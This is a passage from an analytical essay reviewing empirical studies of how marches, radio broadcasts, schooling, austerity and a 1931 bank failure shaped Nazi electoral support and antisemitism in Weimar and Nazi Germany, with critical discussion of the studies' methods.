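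This part of the study is ingenious, but its findings are less certain. Neighborhoods linked by the epidemic also tended to have similar residents, who may have turned to the Nazis at the same time without influencing one another. Caprettini and colleagues controlled for differences in class and wealth. They also simulated 500 alternative pairs of marches to check whether central or well-connected precincts would have appeared to respond to any route. The estimated indirect effect fell by about 17%.

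### Why marches might work where speeches did not

Caprettini and colleagues say their findings are a reason to doubt the null result for speeches. If propaganda spreads through social ties, people in some unvisited counties were indirectly exposed to Hitler's speeches, and comparing those counties with visited ones would understate the effect. Selb and Munzert's excluded zones guard against this only over short distances, and a man who heard Hitler in one city might well have written to a brother in another.

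Backlash could also have canceled out gains from the speeches, but this explanation fits marches better. A march passes everyone on the street, while people choose to attend a speech, and most of Hitler's opponents presumably stayed away. Caprettini and colleagues found no such split in the vote around the places where Hitler spoke in the Hamburg area.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the effects in Hamburg are small too. The gain of one point applies to a precinct where every household was near a march. If a fifth of a county's voters lived that close to a route, the direct gain across the county would be 0.2 points, too small for Selb and Munzert to distinguish from zero. Hamburg was also a single city and an old stronghold of the labor movement, so the effects of two marches there can't show what thousands of Nazi events did across Germany.

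The marches did not depend on a gifted speaker. Party leaders addressed the crowd at the end of the route, but most people near it saw only uniformed columns passing by. Caprettini and colleagues tentatively suggest that the display impressed middle-class voters by showing that the party could organize and keep order. When the Nazis marched through Hamburg again in February 1933, with Hitler already chancellor, the researchers found no effect on the vote, perhaps because people already knew the party was well organized. If this explanation is right, people in April 1932 were persuaded by the sight of thousands of disciplined followers, which the party could not have staged without an existing organization.

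## Radio before and after the Nazis controlled it

Broadcasting took far less organization than a march, but the Nazis needed the German government's permission, which it almost always refused until 1933. Once Hitler was chancellor, they had almost exclusive use of the radio. Adena and colleagues used this reversal to estimate how radio affected the Nazi vote, first when the broadcasts opposed the party and then when they supported it.

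### Who was on the air

German radio began in 1923 and mostly offered music, plays, lectures and weather reports. A 1926 regulation banned political content, and stations carried nothing about the May 1928 election campaign. The policy changed in 1929, when the Nazis and other right-wing parties organized a referendum against the reparations Germany owed after the First World War. Ministers opposed the referendum on air, and from then on political broadcasts became more common and favored the government and democracy.

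Adena and colleagues documented the change by listing the known radio appearances of politicians up to March 1933.

| Campaign | Nazi appearances | Others on the air |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 1928 | 0 | No campaign broadcasts |
| September 1930 | 0 | All the other major parties except the Communists |
| Spring 1932 (presidential) | 0 | Hindenburg's side only |
| July 1932 | 3 | Government 16 times, plus other opposition parties except the Communists |
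| November 1932 | 0 | Government 17 times, including 9 by Chancellor Franz von Papen |
| March 1933 | 28 | The Nazis' conservative coalition partner 12 times |

The three Nazi radio appearances in the summer of 1932 came while Papen was seeking closer ties with the party. Hitler had never spoken on the radio before he became chancellor, but he then spoke 16 times in five weeks.

A Nazi tribute to Joseph Goebbels in the German Propaganda Archive illustrates that before 1933 the chancellor had access to the radio that the party lacked. The tribute makes fun of Heinrich Brüning, then chancellor, for refusing Goebbels's repeated challenges to a debate. Goebbels instead took a recording of one of Brüning's radio speeches to the Sport Palace, a large hall in Berlin, and debated the recording.

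### Separating radio from other differences between places

Adena and colleagues looked at how well each district could receive broadcasts, because comparing people with and without radios would be misleading. The monthly fee alone was about four hours' pay for an unskilled worker, and owners were more likely to live in cities. The researchers predicted reception in 958 districts from the location, frequency and power of every transmitter, using an engineering model of how signals weaken over distance and terrain. Two districts equally far from a transmitter could get quite different signals if hills stood between it and one of them.

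Better reception brought more listeners. In 1931 the average district had 19 radio subscriptions per 100 households, and a signal 10 decibels stronger added about two more.

Reception was not random, however, because engineers placed transmitters where they would reach the most people. Adena and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. The first was to compare districts within the same region, adjusting for population, distance to a large city, altitude, religion, occupation, unemployment and the vote in 1924. The second was a version of difference-in-differences that followed each district through several elections. In simplified form, it estimates this equation:

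V = a + b + βS + controls

V is the Nazi share of the vote in a district at one election, and S is the strength of the signal there at the time. The term a differs by district and removes lasting local differences, while b differs by election and removes national swings. Economists call these terms fixed effects. β is the effect of one extra decibel, estimated from districts where reception improved more than it did elsewhere. Reception improved a lot in this period because the combined power of German transmitters almost quadrupled between September 1930 and November 1932.

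Either method could still give a wrong answer if places with good reception were already turning away from the Nazis for some other reason. Adena and colleagues checked for this with placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. They compared signal strength at five dates with election results from 1920 to 1928, which political broadcasts can't have changed because they began in 1929. If signal strength reflected some other difference between places, it would probably be related to these earlier results too. Of 120 comparisons, four were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the six or so expected by chance.

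Another concern was that officials might have strengthened the signal in certain places for political reasons. The effect shrank by about a third when the analysis used only each district's signal in 1928, before radio turned political.

### The effect on votes and party membership

Between 1930 and 1932, when the broadcasts favored the government, a signal 10 decibels stronger reduced the Nazi share of the vote by about 0.8 percentage points. Comparing districts shows a similar pattern. For every additional 10 decibels of signal strength, the Nazi gain since the previous election was about 0.6 points smaller in September 1930 but about 0.4 points larger in March 1933. These estimates hardly changed when Adena and colleagues accounted for the number of speeches Hitler had given in a district, or for its newspapers and cinemas.

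Radio had no clear effect on turnout, so it seems to have changed which party people voted for more than whether they voted. Where reception was better, fewer people supported the referendum of 1929, and Hindenburg did better in the presidential election of 1932. Reception had no detectable effect on how many people joined the Nazi Party in the year before Hitler's appointment. Between February and May 1933, an extra 10 decibels of signal strength was associated with about 5% more new members. By then, though, joining had practical advantages, and some of the listeners who joined may have learned from the radio mainly that the Nazis would stay in power.

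Adena and colleagues also estimated how Germany would have voted without radio. The Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%, and 41.0% in March 1933 instead of 43.9%. They call these effects modest but important. In 1930, for instance, the higher figure would have put the party close behind the Social Democrats, who came first with 24.5%, and might have given it more bargaining power two years earlier.

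The direction of these effects is better established than their size. To estimate the vote in a Germany without radio, Adena and colleagues converted each district's signal into the number of subscriptions it would normally produce, then extended the trend down to zero. In 1930 the converted figures ran from 15 to 32 per 100 households, so zero is far outside the data. Their standard errors also imply wide 95% ranges, roughly 1.5 to 6.7 points for the votes the Nazis lost because of radio in 1930 and −0.3 to 6.0 points for the votes they gained from it in 1933. The 1933 result is weaker, both because its range includes zero and because it appears only after an adjustment for population. The adjustment is sensible, but without it districts with good and bad reception hardly differed.

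### Two persuasion rates that are hard to compare

Adena and colleagues calculated a persuasion rate of 36.8% for the 1930 message against voting for extremists and 9.8% for the 1933 message to vote for the Nazis. At first sight, the Weimar government's broadcasts look almost four times as persuasive as Hitler's.

But the two rates refer to different groups. An anti-Nazi message can only persuade people who would otherwise vote for the Nazis, a small group in 1930, while a pro-Nazi message can persuade anyone else, including people who would have stayed home. Adena and colleagues used a separate formula for each rate, and they stress that the difference matters especially in a country with many parties.

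The two effects are easier to compare as numbers of votes. On the assumptions behind the 36.8% figure, about 190 of every 1,000 radio listeners who voted in 1930 would have chosen the Nazis if they had heard no broadcasts, and the broadcasts turned 70 of them away. Of every 1,000 listeners who voted in March 1933, about 430 would have chosen the Nazis anyway. That leaves 570, plus about 130 other listeners who would not have voted, and 9.8% of those 700 people is 69. The two sets of broadcasts therefore moved almost the same number of votes per listener. With the converted measure of reception, the numbers are 81 and 53, still a much smaller gap than the one between the persuasion rates.

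These figures depend on a guess about how many people listened to each radio. Official statistics gave about 2.5 eligible voters per household, but Adena and colleagues assumed four listeners per subscription because neighbors and clubs listened together, some people were exempt from the fee, and others evaded it. On that assumption, radio reached about 18 million of the 44.7 million eligible voters in March 1933. With two listeners per subscription, the same change in votes would have come from half as many people, so the persuasion rates double to 73.6% and 19.6%. With seven listeners, they fall to 21.0% and 5.6%. The guess affects both rates in the same proportion, so it can't explain the gap between them.

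The comparison per listener is the most informative result on the question of demagogues. The broadcasts of 1930 to 1932 came largely from ministers explaining government policy. The interior minister, Wilhelm von Gayl, opened a series in June 1932 by assuring listeners that ministers would not talk every day and disturb their evening rest. The broadcasts of 1933 included speeches by Hitler, one of the most famous orators of the century. If his skill as a speaker had mattered most, he should have moved far more votes per listener than the ministers did, but there is no sign that he did.

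The test is rough. The Nazis had only five weeks of radio, while the government's broadcasts had built up since 1929. The voters most open to Hitler had mostly joined him by 1933, so the rest were probably harder to win. The Nazi campaign was also aimed mainly at poor and uneducated workers, few of whom owned a radio. The margins of error are wide enough that Hitler's own speeches could have had a larger effect. Still, unremarkable speakers seem to have taken a substantial number of votes from the Nazis when the party could not reply on the air.

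### The election of March 1933

Radio was only one of the Nazis' new advantages in March 1933. Besides the emergency decree and the arrests of Communist leaders, Adena and colleagues mention action against the Communist and socialist newspapers and violent attacks on Social Democratic meetings. This terror would bias their estimate if it was worse where reception was good, perhaps because both were concentrated around cities, but not if it affected districts with good and bad reception alike. Adjusting for population and distance to a city reduces the risk of bias but can't eliminate it.

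Terror may also have made the broadcasts more effective. Listeners who heard Hitler on the radio every few days, and could no longer buy an opposition paper, heard one side of the argument and were regularly reminded that the Nazis now ran the police. If they voted Nazi, fear or a wish to be on the winning side may have mattered as much as anything Hitler said.

After November 1932, radio attacks on the Nazis stopped at the same time as Nazi propaganda began on the air. Some of the party's extra gain in places with good reception may have come from voters who had been put off by the earlier broadcasts and returned once they ended. The 2.9 points would then overstate how many new supporters Nazi propaganda won.

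### Control of the radio came after office

Most of the growth in the Nazi vote came before 1933, while radio either avoided politics or was mostly hostile to the party. Hitler's broadcasts therefore did not cause that growth. He gained the use of radio by becoming chancellor, through a deal among politicians rather than by persuading listeners.

Hitler's predecessors had made the radio easier to take over. In the second half of 1932, Papen's government centralized the regional broadcasting companies, put them under the Interior Ministry and ordered a daily "Government Hour" on every station. Hitler, who had been kept off the air, inherited this control when he took office and could use it to exclude everyone else. However skilled a speaker was, he could reach radio listeners only if the government let him broadcast.

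In *The Radio as the Eighth Great Power*, an August 1933 speech, Goebbels said that the Nazis could not have taken power, or used it as they had, without "the radio and the airplane." Adena and colleagues quote this claim but leave out the airplane. Some historians accept that propaganda was as important as Goebbels said, while Clemens Zimmermann argues that Goebbels's constant boasting misled later generations into believing it.

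The claim about taking power does not fit the dates. In the same speech, Goebbels said that the Nazis had spent the period before 30 January winning power, and they made only four radio appearances in that time. He also complained that the republic's governments had been reluctant to use radio for politics, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that radio decided the struggle. Hitler did have the use of an airplane in 1932, but his visits won him few votes.

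Goebbels was also promoting a cheap new radio, the People's Receiver, which went on sale for 76 marks at the Berlin radio exhibition he was opening. According to DW's *Nazi radio propaganda turns 90*, people bought 100,000 of them at the exhibition, when about four million households were paying the radio fee. The set, which later became a symbol of Nazi propaganda, went on sale five months after the last election in which other parties could compete.

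His claim about using power has better support. Radio probably helped the party in March 1933 and brought it new members that spring, and Adena and colleagues found that it later encouraged antisemitic acts in places where prejudice was already strong. In his diary in early February 1933, at least in the edited version he published later, Goebbels himself correctly placed gaining power before using radio. He wrote that the campaign would now be easy because "we can call on all the resources of the State", and he named radio and the press among them.

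## Nazi antisemitic propaganda and the prejudice already there

Researchers have studied how Germans treated Jews and what they said about them to find out whether Nazi broadcasts and school lessons created hostility in people who had none or activated hostility that was already there. Election results can't measure the effect of propaganda once the party had a monopoly on it, because no German election after March 1933 was competitive.

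### Radio and the denunciation of Jews

Adena and colleagues measured antisemitism by recording whether each German city had an antisemitic incident, such as a hostile demonstration, a beating or damage to property, in each year from 1929 to 1934. They drew on histories of Germany's Jewish communities. In 1933 and 1934, a radio signal 10 decibels stronger raised the chance of an incident by about 2.4 percentage points. Antisemitic messages were still fairly rare on the air in those years, so some people may have been responding to the regime's general tone. Between 1929 and 1932, when the Nazis were almost entirely off the air, radio had no clear effect.

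For the later 1930s they used three other measures. The first was the number of Jews deported from each city before 1942. Deportation was state policy, but local officials and neighbors influenced who was taken. The historian Robert Gellately found that most cases brought against Jews by the Gestapo, the secret police, began with a denunciation by local people. The measure is imperfect because mass deportations to the East began in 1941 and depended less on neighbors.

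The second measure was the number of readers' letters in *Der Stürmer*, a violently antisemitic Nazi newspaper, from 1935 to 1938. *Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2011) quotes one from a Hamburg schoolgirl, who complained that German girls in her school walked arm in arm with Jewish friends. Other letters denounced people by name for talking to Jews or doing business with them. The third measure was whether a town's synagogue was damaged in the Night of Broken Glass, the nationwide attack on Jews in November 1938.

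Cities with a radio signal one standard deviation stronger had 21% more deportations and 22% more letters. The average city had 11.7 deportations and 1.76 letters. Radio had no clear effect on attacks on synagogues, perhaps because the party organized the attacks and its own men carried out most of them.

### Where the broadcasts backfired

Adena and colleagues tested whether these effects depended on older prejudice. One of their measures of antisemitism before the Nazis was whether a town had killed its Jews during the Black Death, the plague of 1348 to 1350. This measure covers only the roughly 300 towns that had a Jewish community at the time. The table shows the effect of a signal one standard deviation stronger. The last row is an approximate calculation from their coefficients.

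| Towns | Deportations | Letters to *Der Stürmer* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | +21% | +22% |
| Medieval Jewish community, no pogrom | −28% | −45% |
| Medieval Jewish community, pogrom | about +14% | about +17% |

Propaganda seems to have backfired in towns that had no pogrom against Jews six centuries earlier, as the Nazi marches did in parts of Hamburg. Adena and colleagues also describe propaganda's effect in the pogrom towns as 2.6 to 3.8 times the average. Their coefficients do not support this, because the two that apply to those towns add up to an effect close to the average. The backfiring is the more striking result, but it is based on only about 80 towns, and the evidence is weak for deportations.

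The other measure was the 1924 vote for the National Socialist Freedom Party, an alliance of antisemitic nationalists that included members of the banned Nazi Party. Where that vote was one standard deviation above average, radio's effect on deportations was about twice as large as in an average place, and its effect on letters was 1.8 times as large. Where the party had no votes, the effect was close to zero but did not reverse. Adena and colleagues had not expected a reversal, since people who rejected one small party might still have disliked Jews. The results for both measures suggest that propaganda had more effect where prejudice was older or stronger, but only the results for the medieval measure suggest that it harmed the Nazi cause elsewhere.

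Adena and colleagues use the reversal to test whether radio changed what listeners believed or only coordinated existing antisemites by signaling that they would go unpunished. In a tolerant town, that signal should encourage the few local antisemites or have no effect, since it gives nobody a reason to stop. So if better reception reduced hostile acts there, some listeners must have changed their minds. Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners who knew the claims about Jews were false came to think worse of the regime, and may have become more willing to resist it or to hide Jews.

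This is good evidence that radio affected beliefs in tolerant towns, though it did so by turning people against the message. In the towns with a history of hatred, the increase could still have come entirely from coordination, because the data can't distinguish someone who learned to hate Jews from someone who learned that he could safely denounce them. Deportations from the tolerant towns may also have fallen because Jews who heard the broadcasts left Germany sooner, though that would not explain why fewer people wrote to *Der Stürmer*.

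### Local antisemitism since the Black Death

In *Persecution Perpetuated*, Voigtländer and Voth use massacres of Jews in 1349 to measure attitudes in German towns in the 1930s. When the plague reached Germany, many people accused Jews of poisoning the wells, and in town after town they murdered the Jewish population, often by burning. Of 299 towns with a documented Jewish community and a clear record, 218 had a pogrom and 81 did not. Voigtländer and Voth assume that antisemitism was weaker in the 81, and they compare the two groups almost six hundred years later.

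| Towns with a medieval Jewish community | Pogrom in 1348–50 | No pogrom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical attack on Jews in the 1920s | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| Hotel, inn or restaurant openly closed to Jews, 1931 | 8.3% | 3.7% |
| Synagogue damaged or destroyed, 1938 | 95% | 82% |

The Nazi vote in 1928 was also about 1.5 percentage points higher in towns with a medieval pogrom, and the party's average in these towns was under 4% that year. For example, Königheim and Wertheim are about 10 kilometers apart, and both had a medieval Jewish community. The Nazis won 1.6% of the 1928 vote in Königheim, which had no pogrom, and 8.1% in Wertheim, which had one.

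The pogrom towns might have been more right-wing, so Voigtländer and Voth compared two nationalist parties in the election of May 1924. One had split from the other because it wanted more radical antisemitism. The more antisemitic party did 2 to 3 points better in the pogrom towns, while the other did 2 to 4 points worse.

Jews had largely disappeared from Germany by the end of the fifteenth century and did not begin to return until the seventeenth. For generations, parents must have passed on a hatred of people whom neither they nor their children had met. Voigtländer and Voth mention that passion plays blaming Jews for the death of Christ and demeaning carvings on churches helped sustain this hatred. Most of the towns were small, and few people moved between them. The pattern was absent among members of the Hanseatic League, a medieval alliance of trading cities, and weaker in towns that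 had grown quickly since 1750. Perhaps prejudice hurt merchants' business, and newcomers weakened local tradition.

The link between medieval pogroms and the Nazi vote had disappeared by 1933. In 1930 the pogrom towns' extra support for the party was no larger in percentage points than in 1928, although the party's total vote in these towns had grown about fivefold. The party had toned down its antisemitism after 1928 to attract middle-class voters. Old local hatred therefore helps explain who supported the Nazis when they were a fringe party, but not why they became a mass party. Many later voters may well have been antisemites too, but they were no more concentrated in the towns with the longest history of hatred than elsewhere.

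One of several objections to the study is that some of its comparisons depend on very few events. The 1.3% figure for attacks in the 1920s represents one town out of 79, so attacks in two more towns would have tripled it.

The economist Morgan Kelly objects more generally to research that traces modern attitudes to the distant past. *The standard errors of persistence* (Kelly 2019) opens with the example of the link between medieval pogroms and Nazi zeal. Neighboring places resemble each other in many ways, so 300 towns provide less evidence than 300 unrelated cases would. A test that ignores this will too often find a connection between two things that merely follow the same regional pattern. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied three checks for such patterns to 25 studies of this kind. The effects typically shrank by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer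 statistically significant. Voigtländer and Voth have a partial answer, since their results mostly hold when they compare only nearby towns with different medieval histories.

Other critics have re-examined the medieval record and the data. Guinnane and Hoffman (2025) reconsider *Persecution Perpetuated* as an influential example of work that explains Nazi-era behavior by much earlier events. Joseph Francis recoded about 8% of the towns. Voigtländer and Voth (2026), in *Persistence Perpetuated*, reply that many of his changes are mistakes and that most of their individual results stay significant even with his coding.

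The dispute also matters for the radio study, because its evidence of backfire relies on the same medieval data. The study's finding that radio had a larger effect where the far right had been strong in 1924 does not rely on that data.

### What the schools did to children

Most Germans who listened to the radio in 1937 had grown up before the Nazis came to power and already had some opinion of Jews. Young children had not yet formed one, and the regime controlled what they learned. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for lasting effects in a national survey that asked seven questions about Jews in 1996 and again in 2006. They used the answers of about 5,300 people with German parents and grandparents in 264 towns and cities.

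Respondents counted as committed antisemites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point scale to each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly responsible for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims for money. About 10% of respondents born in the 1930s met this definition, compared with about 3% of those born after 1950. After adjusting for education and other characteristics, the share among those born in the 1930s was 5.8 percentage points higher than among everyone else, and 3.9 points higher than among others born before 1950.

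Old age is unlikely to explain the difference, since people born before 1930 were less extreme than those born in the 1930s. But men born in the 1920s had also spent part of their youth under the Nazis, and they were not unusually likely to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that many of the most fanatical young men had volunteered for the Waffen-SS, the military branch of the SS, and died in the war. In support of this, women born in the 1920s were unusually likely to be committed antisemites, and places with more antisemitic activity had fewer surviving men of that age to survey.

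A harder problem is that people born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, defeat and foreign occupation as children. Some may have grown up resentful because of the war rather than their schooling. The youngest also had very little Nazi schooling, since a child born in 1939 was only six when the regime fell. Voigtländer and Voth answer that children can acquire prejudice before they start school, and cite the memoirs of Alfons Heck, a former Hitler Youth leader who remembered daily nationalist instruction at five and six.

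The effect also varied with local history. Between 1890 and 1912, parties with an exclusively anti-Jewish program ran for the German parliament, and in some districts they won more than 40% of the vote. The excess among people born in the 1930s was larger in places where these parties had done well. The coefficients imply an excess of about 4.3 percentage points in a town where the parties had won no votes, and about 8.3 points where they had averaged 10%.

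Voigtländer and Voth emphasize the larger figure because it shows that indoctrination worked best where prejudice already existed. But the smaller figure also matters for the question of conversion, because even where voters had shown no support for antisemitic parties, growing up under the Nazis seems to have more than doubled the share of committed antisemites. Some of those places were probably less tolerant than they look, since the analysis counts a town as having no antisemitic votes even if no such party ran there. Still, there is no sign of the backfire that Adena and colleagues found with radio. Children may have known too little about Jews to recognize that what they heard was false.

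### Why schools seem to have mattered more than radio

Children were exposed to antisemitic propaganda at school, on the radio and in films. To separate these influences, Voigtländer and Voth compared places with different numbers of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi Party members per person. None of these measures predicted where the excess antisemitism among people born under the regime would be larger, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a large effect.

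That leaves schools and the Hitler Youth as the most likely causes, but the evidence is indirect because both operated everywhere in Germany, so there were no towns without them for comparison. The result does not contradict the radio study by Adena and colleagues, which measured what people, mostly adults, did in the 1930s. The survey measured what people who had been children then still believed about sixty years later.

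Schools taught antisemitism in every subject. *Taught to hate* (Voigtländer and Voth 2015) reproduces an arithmetic exercise in which pupils used Germany's total population and its number of Jews to calculate the percentage of "aliens" (less than 1%). Outside school, children had to join the Hitler Youth, whose official training handbook had 45 pages on race out of 105.

This is the strongest evidence that a regime can implant a belief in a large population, but doing so took far more than persuasive speech. The Nazis already ran the state. They made school and the youth movement compulsory, silenced anyone who might have contradicted the lessons in public, and had up to twelve years to teach the same children. Most of the people who delivered the message were ordinary teachers and youth leaders. Even then, about nine in ten of those born in the 1930s did not qualify as committed antisemites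 when surveyed, though some had probably held such views in 1945 and later given them up. Parents could also partly protect their children. Heck wrote that his generation had no chance unless their parents were brave enough to pass on their own opposition, and that few were.

### Activation can be enough

In a 1983 essay, Kershaw argued that Nazi propaganda worked mainly where it could build on values and prejudices that Germans already had. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier draws on Kershaw's work in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), which disputes the common belief that people are gullible. In Mercier's view, people judge what they hear by what they already believe and how much they trust the speaker, so they readily accept propaganda that confirms their opinions and mostly reject the rest.

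Voth, whose study found that Nazi schooling was highly effective, told the Associated Press that indoctrination has to be compatible with "something people already believe", according to The Forward's *Germans Who Grew Up in Nazi Era More Anti-Semitic*. Voigtländer and Voth point out that Goebbels held a similar view of propaganda.

The radio results fit Mercier's argument well. The survey results fit it less well, because Nazi schooling seems to have produced antisemites even in places with little sign of earlier prejudice. Mercier could reply that young children have few beliefs to check a lesson against and usually have good reason to trust a teacher. That is plausible, but it means the resistance Mercier describes depends on people having another source of information, which a government can take away.

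Propaganda can still matter a great deal if it only activates existing prejudice. Antisemitism had existed in Germany for centuries, yet by 1914 the parties devoted to it had shrunk to near insignificance. Within thirty years the German state was murdering Jews by the million. *Paranoia and Partisanship*, a review of research on genocide, argues that prejudices do not cause violence by themselves, but that people mobilize them "in conditions of emergency." If that is right, a prejudice can stay fairly harmless for a long time, and whatever activates it can determine whether it leads to violence.

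Propaganda also does not need to activate prejudice in many people. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of the adults in a town are willing to denounce a neighbor and that propaganda raises this to 2.5%. An opinion poll would hardly detect the change, but the police would have a quarter more informers. The regime needed most other people only to stay passive. Kershaw concluded from his research on Bavaria that most people there were more indifferent to the fate of the Jews than actively hostile, and that this was enough for the regime to proceed.

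Propaganda could also build new beliefs on an old dislike. According to The National Interest's *The Roots of Hitler's Hate*, the central claim of Nazi wartime propaganda was that an international Jewish conspiracy sought to exterminate the Germans, which made mass murder look like self-defense. The claim drew on centuries of hatred, but a person could dislike Jews without believing in such a conspiracy. Propaganda that convinced someone of it did more than activate his existing prejudice, even if that prejudice made the claim easier to accept. The propaganda scholar Nicholas O'Shaughnessy, quoted by Jewish Journal, similarly argues that propaganda can reinterpret a culture until people think they are behaving morally.

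This reply is persuasive about the harm propaganda can do, but it does not show that propaganda is a route to power. A denunciation in 1937 was dangerous because the Gestapo would act on it. Ten years earlier, no German police force would have acted on a report that a neighbor was friendly with Jews, however many townspeople shared the informer's prejudice.

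## Economic crisis, grievance and party organization in the Nazi vote

The Nazis won 2.6% of the vote in 1928 and 37.3% four years later. Prejudice against Jews was already centuries old, so it can't explain this rise by itself. The economy changed far more in those years. Industrial output fell by about 40% from its peak, and unemployment rose from 1.4 million in 1928 to 5.6 million in 1932. Researchers have used differences in hardship from place to place to estimate how much it helped the Nazis.

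### Which voters turned to the Nazis

Most of the unemployed did not vote for Hitler. King, Rosen and colleagues (2008), in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, explain the Nazi surge as retrospective voting, in which people judge a government by how they have fared under it. They argue that the voters hurt most by the Depression, who were also the most likely to oppose the government, belonged to groups with different interests, so some turned to the Nazis and others turned away.

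Because ballots were secret, King and colleagues had to infer how each group voted from local election results and population figures. Such inferences can easily be wrong, because a party that does well in towns with high unemployment may get its votes from people there who still have work.

According to the summary in *From Finance to Fascism* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2020), the groups that moved most strongly toward the Nazis included self-employed people in areas of high unemployment and domestic employees in areas of low or moderate unemployment. The unemployed themselves were more likely to vote Communist. A shopkeeper in a town of idle factories lost customers but still had a shop, and he presumably saw little to like in a party that wanted to abolish private property.

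Catholic areas supported Hitler less, according to a summary of the study in The Wilson Quarterly (2009), because the church strongly discouraged its members from voting Nazi and ran relatively well-funded welfare programs.

These differences came on top of a national swing. In an excerpt published in Swissinfo's *Vote for Hitler “normal” in economic context*, King and colleagues report that most social groups moved in the same direction by about the same amount. They consider the swing similar to almost every other in the history of democratic elections. If so, voters did not need an exceptional speaker to turn them against the government. But retrospective voting better explains why people abandoned the established parties than why so many chose the Nazis.

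### Budget cuts

Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, responded to the slump by cutting spending and raising taxes, mostly through emergency decrees. Voters could therefore blame the government for making their losses worse, and Brüning became known as the "Hunger Chancellor". Twelve days after his last such decree, Hitler published a pamphlet predicting that the decree would "help my party to victory".

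Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues (2021), in *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party*, tested that prediction with data from 98 cities and about 1,000 districts. They followed the same places through the four elections from 1930 to 1933, adjusting for unemployment and a measure of economic output. Where city spending was one standard deviation lower, the Nazi vote was about 0.4 standard deviations higher (95% range 0.15 to 0.68). Across their measures of austerity, the effect was mostly between a quarter and a half of a standard deviation. The simple correlation between the change in a city's spending and its Nazi gain from 1930 to July 1932 was −0.32, so spending alone accounts for about a tenth of the variation in that gain.

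Some cities may have cut spending more because their economies were weaker, in which case the slump itself could have produced the extra Nazi votes. To address this, Galofré-Vilà and colleagues used each city's dependence on national funds in 1929, before the cuts. Cities that relied more on this money lost more when the government reduced it, whatever their local politics. The resulting estimate was slightly larger than the ordinary one but less precise. The researchers also compared neighboring districts on opposite sides of state borders, which had similar economies but different state budgets, and again found more Nazi votes where austerity was harsher.

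The effect was larger in rural areas and in places with many civil servants or self-employed people, which fits what King and colleagues found. Cuts to health and welfare spending seem to have mattered most. In the larger cities, Nazi gains were also correlated with rising death rates, and adjusting for mortality reduced the estimated effect of health spending by about a third. This evidence is only suggestive, because the health estimate in this smaller sample was statistically weak even before the adjustment.

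The votes the Nazis gained from local austerity seem to have come mainly from Brüning's own Center Party. But the Center Party's national share fell only from 12.1% in 1928 to 11.8% in 1930, so it can't have supplied many of the millions of new Nazi votes. The first austerity decree also came only two months before the Nazis' breakthrough in the September 1930 election. Austerity probably contributed more to their later growth than to the breakthrough itself.

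### A bank failure with a scapegoat

People who lose income have a reason to reject the government, but the loss alone does not determine whom they blame. The Nazis blamed Jews, and a bank failure in July 1931 gave them an example to cite.

Danatbank, the second-largest bank in Germany, collapsed after a textile company defaulted on loans equal to 80% of the bank's equity. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Dresdner, another large bank, also failed, and a three-week bank holiday followed. Jakob Goldschmidt, a prominent Jewish banker, headed Danatbank. Goebbels immediately told party propagandists to exploit the crisis, and regional Nazi newspapers claimed that Goldschmidt had profited from Germany's misery.

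*Financial Crises and Political Radicalization*, the final version of the study by Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, compares 209 cities. It counts a city as exposed to Danat if the bank had a branch there or did business with companies that held an unusually large share of local corporate assets. Between September 1930 and July 1932, the Nazi vote rose by 17.2 percentage points in the average city, and by 2.9 points more in exposed cities than in similar unexposed ones. Before the bank failed, support for the party did not differ between the two groups.

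Incomes also fell 7.8 percentage points more in the exposed cities, on top of an average decline of about 14 percent. But Dresdner's failure reduced local incomes by about as much, and the Nazis made no significant extra gain where Dresdner had branches.

Dresdner also had Jews in leading positions. The difference was that Goldschmidt had become the public face of the crisis. In a collection of mostly Austrian newspapers, his name appeared about 50 times as often during and after the crisis as before, while mentions of the leading managers at Dresdner and Deutsche Bank hardly changed.

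Doerr and colleagues then divided the cities by their history of antisemitism.

| Cities | Extra Nazi gain where Danat was present (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| All | 2.9 |
| No votes for antisemitic parties before 1914 | 1.9 |
| Some votes for antisemitic parties before 1914 | 6.0 |
| No pogrom before 1929 | 1.8 |
| Pogrom before 1929 | 6.1 |

Danat's collapse increased the Nazi vote about three times as much in cities with a history of antisemitism as in cities without one. In cities without Danat, such a history generally brought the Nazis no significant extra gain after the crisis. Prejudice and financial loss therefore seem to have strengthened each other's effect, apparently because people who already distrusted Jews found the Nazi explanation for the loss easier to believe.

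The larger estimates rest on only about 50 cities each. Danat's collapse was more conspicuous than Dresdner's, and that alone might have caused more anger at the government, though it would not explain why the effect was so much larger in antisemitic cities. Adjusting for income reduced Danat's effect on the vote by no more than a tenth, but Doerr and colleagues had city income figures only for 1928 and 1934, and better data might have shown a larger role for economic loss.

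Some people seem to have changed how they treated Jews as well as how they voted. *From Finance to Fascism* reports that in cities affected by Danat's failure, marriages between Jews and non-Jews fell by an extra 15 to 17% after the crisis, while marriages within each faith did not. Doerr and colleagues identified the couples by surname in records from 50 cities. The drop suggests that hostility grew, though some couples may only have feared what their neighbors would think.

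The scapegoat story did not depend on Hitler's oratory. The government had banned the national Nazi press for much of the crisis, so local papers and party speakers had to spread the story, and mainstream newspapers had already made Goldschmidt notorious. The party's paper later called the summer of 1931 a turning point in its appeal to the middle class. That claim was self-serving, but the voting figures are broadly consistent with it.

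### How clubs helped the party recruit

A voter who is angry at the government and blames the Jews still has to choose a party. According to the old "mass society" theory, people turned to the Nazis because modernization had cut them off from family, village and church, which left them lonely and easy for a demagogue like Hitler to sway.

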